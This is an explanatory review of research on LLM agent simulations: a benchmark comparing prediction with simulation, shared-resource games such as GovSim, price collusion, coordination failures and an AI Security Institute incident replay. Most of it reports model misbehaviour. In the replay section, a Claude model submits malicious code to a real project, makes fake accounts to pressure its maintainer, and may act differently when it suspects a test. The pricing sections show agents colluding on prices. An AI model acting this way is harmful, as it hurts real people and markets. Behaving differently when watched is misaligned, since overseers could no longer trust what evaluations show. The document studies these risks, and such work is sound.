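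The benchmark contains 30 classic experiments, each varying one factor between conditions. Eight language models first predicted the direction of each effect, then acted as the participants. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one, so guessing gives about 0. Every model predicted better than it simulated, with scores from 0.533 to 0.847 for prediction and from 0.140 to 0.453 for simulation. GLM-5.3, which scored highest on both, was also tested on the variations.

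| What GLM-5.3 did | Score |
|---|---|
| Predicted the effect | 0.847 |
| Acted as the participants | 0.453 |
| The same, with neutral background information | 0.433 |
| The same, with historical material about the classic studies | 0.413 |
| The same, with its own prediction in the prompt | 0.520 |
| The same, with the worst of five rewordings of the role instruction | 0.220 |
| The same, with the best of the five | 0.593 |
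| Wrote explicit rules for the participants | 0.853 |

None of the added knowledge significantly improved the simulation. For the model's own prediction, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.027 to 0.233. A gain at the upper end would close more than half of the gap between simulation and prediction, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain. Rewording the instruction changed the score much more, although comparing the best and worst of five wordings exaggerates the range. The high prediction scores may also be partly due to recall, since the studies are well known.

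The last row shows that the tasks were achievable. When GLM-5.3 wrote rules for the participants instead of playing them, the average effect went in the right direction in all 30 experiments. It had full information about how each simulated environment worked, and it may have built the expected results into the rules. Like Schelling's model, these experiments show that some set of rules is enough to produce the effects, but not that people follow those rules.

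The simulations did worse when more steps separated the change from the outcome, which fits the idea that errors accumulate through interaction. But the researchers coded the number of steps by hand, and experiments with more steps may be harder for other reasons. Some simulations failed even without errors accumulating. In one experiment, people were more likely to approve of a comment if its first vote was positive. In the simulated run that Zheng and colleagues examine in detail, all 12 readers approved of the comment whether its first vote was positive, negative or missing.

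## Which findings bear on risks from interacting AI systems

A simulated reader that approves of every comment, whatever the first vote on the comment was, is a poor model of a person. But if a company uses the same agent to moderate its comment pages, the company's moderator really does have that habit. When researchers use agents to study AI systems instead of people, they should compare the simulation with deployed agents instead of with data about people. The simulation has to match those agents' models, tools, permissions and incentives, and the stakes of their actions.

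Some of the earlier criticisms reverse when a simulation is meant to represent deployed AI agents rather than people. Identical agents violate the profile principle of *The PIMMUR Principles* and are a poor substitute for a human population, but a shopping service may deploy thousands of copies of one model. Personas that make agents more human can make them less like the agents a company would run. Project Sid's villagers had game characters' personalities and no owners or customers, so they differ greatly from most deployed agents.

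*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the possible failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two delivery robots each wait for the other to pass. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

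A group can fail in these ways even if every agent does what its owner wants. Two agents that faithfully serve rival owners can still come into conflict, so testing each one alone won't reveal the problem. Hammond and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that developers were testing AI systems in isolation, and called for more multi-agent simulations and for studies of how well such simulations match real deployments.

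### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known simulation of conflict over a shared resource. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The software then reveals all the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

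If the stock is h, a total catch of x keeps next month's stock from shrinking as long as

2 × (h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h / 2

The agents can therefore take 50 tons, or 10 each, from a full lake. If each takes 12 every month, the stock at the start of the month falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and the third catch empties the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on the lake and on two mathematically equivalent versions, a pasture and a polluted river, running each model five times per version. GPT-4o did best and sustained the resource for 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 30% to 75%, so its lead over Claude 3 Opus (7 runs) and GPT-4-turbo (6 runs) may be due to chance. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never sustained the resource for the full 12 months. The simulator counts the fish, so these results don't depend on a judge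 model.

The team then removed the discussions, but only for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, and found that agents overused the resource by 22% more without communication. Removing them for the weakest models would have been pointless, because those models had usually emptied the lake before the first discussion, which comes after the first catch.

Discussion clearly helped these four models, but the ablation can't show that negotiation was the reason, because removing discussion also removes model calls and the text they leave in memory, such as a reminder that 10 tons each is sustainable. Agents might also have benefited from writing private notes about the month's catches. A condition with private notes of the same length as the discussion would separate the effect of negotiation from that of the extra calls and text.

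### A moral question that contains the answer

Piatti and colleagues also tried to improve the agents with universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. Average survival rose by four months.

The software had calculated that amount and put it in the sentence, so the agents received the answer to the arithmetic along with the moral idea. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this could matter. Without the sentence, GPT-4o-mini agents each gained exactly 20 tons, an equal share of all the fish, before the lake collapsed in the first month. With it, each gained exactly 120 tons over 12 months, or 10 tons a month on average.

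Those agents may have become more considerate, or they may have stopped making a mistake about how the lake regrows. The original paper gives some support to the second explanation, because models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch also survived longer (R² = 0.76 to 0.82). A factorial test would settle the question by giving one group of agents that number alone, another the prompt "What if everybody does that?", a third both and a fourth neither.

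In deployed systems, the two explanations require different remedies. If agents overuse a shared computing budget because they miscalculate, showing them the sustainable limit may be enough. If they understand the limit and exceed it for their owners' benefit, the system needs enforcement.

### The same lake with other models and other words

Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishing scenario three times per model. Every model that the original study had also tested passed or failed as before. They then ran a scenario with the same mathematical structure in which the agents removed trash from a shared house. Of the 11 models tested in both scenarios, three survived every fishing run and eight survived every trash run.

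Curvo and colleagues suggest that the explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possibility is that some models tend to name large amounts, which empties a lake but keeps a house clean. Either way, a model's failure in the fishing scenario doesn't show that it will mishandle every resource governed by the same mathematics.

They also mixed models, which matters because agents from different companies will share resources. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents survived all 12 months in every run when grouped with one GPT-4o-mini agent. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one of the three runs lasted that long. GPT-4-turbo had a perfect score among copies of itself, but four GPT-4-turbo agents survived just 3.7 months on average when one GPT-4o-mini agent joined them. A model's score in a uniform group therefore doesn't predict how it will do in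 a mixed one.

Most simulations also give agents equal power, whereas deployed agents often have unequal permissions. In a similar game, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave four agents a shared pool of $120. Agents with equal power kept the pool near its maximum, but it collapsed earlier and more often as inequality increased. Simulating only equally powerful agents could therefore make deployments look safer than they are.

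The strangest GovSim result comes from *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used the game to test what happens when agents read messages from only a few others. In the paper's "corrected" runs, the lake lasted all 12 months every time, in every condition, with between 5 and 24 agents. The correction concerned the inference backend, the software that runs the language model. The corrected runs sent their requests to a separate model server, whereas most of the study's other experiments ran the model inside the simulation program.

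The study's default model is Qwen2.5-7B. Agents using that model emptied the lake in the first month in all three of Curvo and colleagues' runs. Liu and colleagues call their perfect scores structural, because agents can choose a sensible catch without any information that only others have. That may explain why limiting what the agents read made no difference, but it can't explain why every lake survived, since the same basic rules led to collapse in Curvo and colleagues' study.

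The two studies used different software to run the model, different sampling temperatures (0.7 and 0), and probably different prompts, any of which could explain why their results differ. A software fault could easily be mistaken for a failure to cooperate, so a reader can't treat either result as a stable property of Qwen2.5-7B. Because no lake collapsed in the corrected runs, they can't show whether any of the conditions would have prevented a collapse.

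### Do newer models cooperate better?

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight newer models through a harder version of the lake simulation. Each agent needs 7 tons a month, and one that falls short and has no savings drops out permanently. The full lake can still yield 50 tons a month, more than the 35 that five agents need.

| Model | Runs in which the lake lasted 12 months | Runs in which nobody starved either | Agents left at the end (average) |
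|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 |

Newer models don't behave alike. Haiku's lakes lasted 2.6 months on average. GPT-5.4 Mini used exactly 70% of the sustainable yield in every run, with no inequality between agents, as would happen if all five always took the minimum of 7 tons. Its five runs were nearly identical, so they provide little more information than one.

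Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, but most of them starved while the lake still had a healthy stock of fish. The original GovSim could not have detected this failure because it has no minimum catch, so it would have scored the outcome as perfect survival. The failures a simulation can detect therefore depend on which needs its designer gives the agents.

### One law with two previews

Rehm also let agents govern the lake by writing laws as short computer programs. The software tested each proposal on a copy of the simulated world, showed the agents a preview of the law's effects, and put it to a vote. When fish were plentiful, the number of runs in which nobody starved rose from 21 of 40 (52.5%) to 30 of 40 (75%). The evidence for this increase is weak, since p was 0.035 before correction for six comparisons and 0.21 after.

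When the lake could no longer feed everyone, agents often proposed removing members but almost never passed such laws. To find out why, Rehm took one law from a simulation's log and edited two entries in the law's code. One entry set whether the law removed an agent or raised that agent's catch limit, and the other set whether the law took effect immediately or in a later month. Agents running on eight models then voted on the four versions in otherwise identical situations.

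| When the law takes effect | Votes for raising an agent's limit | Votes for removing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, with the affected agent named in the preview | about 60% | 8.3% |
| Later, with no effects in the preview | about 63% | 54.7% |

This is a complete factorial design. Laws that took effect immediately got 51.9 percentage points less support if they removed someone than if they helped them. For laws that took effect later, the difference was 8.3 points, so the interaction was 43.6 points.

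In the deferred version, 66.7% of voters who saw a summary mentioned the removal in their own explanations, so the voters had not simply overlooked it. Showing voters the full code instead of a summary lowered support for both versions but left a large gap, 4.2% against 35.4%. In a follow-up, an immediate removal passed 9.3% of the time when the preview named the agent and 15% when it said only that one agent would be removed, so hiding the name explains little of the effect.

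The experiment is relevant to any system where agents approve rules or code that other agents wrote. It suggests that reviewers may accept a harmful provision because the test they see doesn't trigger it. But it used a single law, and nothing real depended on the votes. Other choices were also very sensitive to wording. On a similar ballot under fatal scarcity, 91% of agents approved their own removal after a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest.

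### Too much alike, or too few sources

Agents can fail to coordinate simply because they reason alike. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, identical agents kept reaching for the same ball when they had to divide the work. The researchers also tested the reverse task, in which both agents had to choose the same target. More randomness in the model's answers sometimes helped agents divide the work, but it made them choose different targets more often when they needed to match.

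Asking the agents to predict each other's choices didn't solve the problem. They predicted correctly more than 90% of the time when they had to make the same choice, but only about 30% of the time when they had to make different ones. An agent that models an identical partner mostly repeats its own reasoning. The agents couldn't send messages, so the test resembles vehicles with an unreliable radio link more than office software, where an agent can usually mark a task as taken.

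Liu and colleagues studied a different failure, in which a prominent but wrong agent misleads a group. Each agent knew one clue to a problem, and the group had to pool the clues to solve it. The researchers fixed the best-connected agent on a wrong answer and varied how many messages the software passed on to the others. With 24 agents, the group was right 5% of the time when each agent saw messages from only the most influential source, and 77% of the time when each saw messages from nearly everyone.

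They also removed the misleading agent and, separately, changed the rule for selecting messages so that no source could dominate. In groups of eight that read few sources, the new rule raised accuracy from 8% to 67% with the misleading agent present, but only from 58% to 68% without it. The rule therefore helps mainly by protecting the group from that agent.

Much of this failure follows from the software, because an agent can't use clues it never receives, however capable it is. The experiment is still useful as a warning to designers. A real system with too many messages for one prompt has to select some of them, and ranking senders by prominence is an obvious way to do that. The same collapse occurred with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but both are small models, so the size of the effect in stronger ones is unknown.

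### Prices without an agreement

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the central experiment on collusion. Language-model agents set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. The agents saw the results of earlier rounds and left themselves notes, but nobody told them to collude and they couldn't talk to each other. Prices still settled above the competitive level.

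Economists often express such results as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a single company that owned them all. If total profit would be 20 under competition and 30 under monopoly, and the agents earn 27, the index is 0.7.

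In the experiment, seemingly innocent changes to the instructions substantially changed how far prices rose, so any single figure for the amount of collusion is hard to apply elsewhere. A shop owner who writes an ordinary instruction about protecting long-term profit could also unintentionally get an agent that avoids competition.

High prices alone don't establish collusion, since an agent may be bad at pricing. Researchers can check this by giving the agent a market without rivals, where the best price is known. They can also force one seller to cut its price and see whether the others retaliate. Further tests by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer suggested that concern about price wars partly explained the high prices. A memory ablation would also help, because a seller that can't see past prices can't punish a rival for an earlier cut.

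This finding has more support from related work than most. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which simple learning algorithms set prices above the competitive level without communicating. It also describes an experiment in which companies run by language models with persistent memory divided up several markets without communicating directly. The failure doesn't appear to depend on one simulator, although its frequency may.

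Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and make purchases. The strongest models came close to the best possible outcome for customers when the search worked ideally. But all the models favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

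If real buyers' agents also favor early offers, businesses will have reason to invest in speed at the expense of quality. The roles in this simulation are close to those of planned products, and the software records who bought what. A simple ablation would hold all offers until the last one arrives and then shuffle them. If that removed the advantage of being early, a marketplace operator could adopt the same rule.

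### What deployed agents can show

There is less evidence from real markets. *Institutional AI* reports that automated repricing is widespread on Amazon Marketplace, so a substantial part of the competition there takes place between programs. This doesn't show that language-model sellers are colluding there, and rising prices wouldn't prove it either, because prices also rise when costs or demand do.

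Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, superficially resembles the missing field study. Many agents with different owners post and reply to one another there, outside any researcher's control. Some of their posts, about founding religions or distrusting humans, attracted wide attention.

An agent's owner writes its standing instructions and can tell it what to post, which makes it hard to know where its ideas came from. The idea for a manifesto, for example, may have come from the model, from other agents' posts or from a person who wanted an amusing screenshot. People also choose which posts to share, so the most famous ones are a poor guide to what the agents usually write.

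The timing of posts helps somewhat to separate an agent's automated activity from its owner's influence, because software that wakes an agent on a schedule tends to produce regular posts. But an agent that posts on schedule may still be following an instruction its owner wrote the day before, so researchers need the owners' instructions as well as the public posts. A study of agents plus their owners may be more relevant than one of agents alone, because deployed agents will have owners, but researchers would be wrong to attribute its results to the agents' interaction.

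### An incident replayed with one fact changed

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) shows how an ablation can get much closer to deployment. In July 2026 the institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

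The institute then replayed the scenario to test whether the model had attacked because it assumed the target was part of the exercise. This time, the researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall. When they asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

This experiment involved only one agent, but it has advantages over the simulated societies. It started from something the model had done with real tools, and the edit tested a specific explanation for that behavior. The result counts against the idea that the model attacked only because nobody had told it the target was real, though the model may have disbelieved the added sentence.

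A replay also starts from a situation chosen because something went wrong in it. If a model attacks in half of the replays of one scenario, that rate doesn't show what share of ordinary tasks lead to an attack. To run a similar test on an agent society, researchers would take the log of a real failure, restore each agent's state from just before the failure, and rerun the interaction many times with one message, permission or module removed.

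### Why recognising the test still matters

When agents stand in for people, the model may recognize the experiment and recall the published result. This is mostly not a problem when the AI system itself is the subject, but the model may act differently when it believes it is being tested.

Common-resource games are especially vulnerable to the problem of models recognizing the experiment. Only 10.5% of the studies of public goods and shared resources in the PIMMUR audit passed the test for unawareness. A model that identifies GovSim as an experiment on cooperation could limit its catch because that is evidently the right answer, then overuse a real computing budget that isn't presented as a moral dilemma. It could also behave worse in the test than in real use, if it treats the simulated lake as a game with no victims.

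The newer Claude models in the institute's replays attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they are safer or behaved better because they suspected a test.

Removing obvious signs of a test helps, but a model may notice the test without mentioning it. A stronger check is to vary the evidence that the situation is real and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers could run the intact and ablated versions of a society both as a labelled exercise and as a plausible work assignment. If a module prevents overuse only in the labelled exercise, nobody should rely on it in deployment.

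### How the findings compare

The next table shows grades for six findings on the features that matter most for deployment. "Match" covers both the agents' situation and the model.

| Finding | Match to deployment | Runs | Models | Robust to wording? | Outcome recorded by the environment? | Field evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Low: a fishing game | 15 per model at first, 3 to 5 in later studies | 15 at first, 8 newer ones later | No: most failing models passed with a household story | Yes | None |
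| Discussion reduces overuse | Low: the same games | 5 per scenario | 4 | Untested | Yes | None |
| Voters accept a removal that takes effect later | Medium: agents review code, with nothing real at stake | 2,382 single votes | 8 | Partly: it holds with a summary or full code | Yes | None |
| A prominent wrong agent misleads the group | Medium: depends on how a real system selects messages | 5 per condition | 2 small model families | Untested | Yes | None |
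| Sellers keep prices above the competitive level | Medium: a realistic task with simulated customers | Repeated for each prompt | Few | Partly: the size of the effect changes | Yes | Programs often compete, but collusion by language models is unproven |
| An agent attacks a real software project | High: real tools and a real target | Repeated replays | Several Claude models | Partly: one added fact made no difference | Yes | The original incident, during a test |

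No finding rates well in every column. The simulated societies provide more controlled comparisons, while the incident replay is more realistic. The price experiments are the best suited to a field study, because sellers' prices are often public and the simulations yield a specific prediction about how rivals respond to a price cut.

### From one failure to a failure rate

A result that changes with the wording of a prompt can still prove that a failure is possible. If even one group of agents empties a lake or keeps prices high, then such agents can do so. Proving this requires working software and a correct record of the outcome, but not a representative sample. For the result to matter in practice, the configuration must also be one that someone could deploy. Similarly, the naming game showed that a committed minority can overturn a convention among agents, though the size of the minority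 varied greatly between models.

Sensitivity to prompt wording can itself be a risk. Ye and colleagues shifted cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by 75 percentage points by changing how their persona was written. The experiment doesn't support a general conclusion about cooperation, but it shows that a company's routine prompt edit could change how its agents treat one another.

How often a failure occurs is a different question, because the answer depends on which configurations people use:

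failure rate in deployment = Σ (share of deployments with a configuration × failure rate in that configuration)

Suppose agents fail in 90% of runs with one prompt and 5% with another. If 1% of deployments use the first prompt and the rest use the second, the overall failure rate is 5.9%. If half use each, it is 47.5%. More simulation runs would give more precise estimates of the failure rate for each prompt, but only data about deployments can show how often each prompt is used.

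Successful runs are even weaker evidence about how often failures occur. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, using a one-sided 95% limit. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, an experimenter would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to the configuration tested. A service that handles a million negotiations a day would have a thousand failures daily at a failure rate of one in a thousand.

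To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to count the failures in a random sample of real interactions, including uneventful ones. They could then replay part of that sample without a particular module or permission to estimate how much removing it changes the failure rate in situations that deployed agents encounter.
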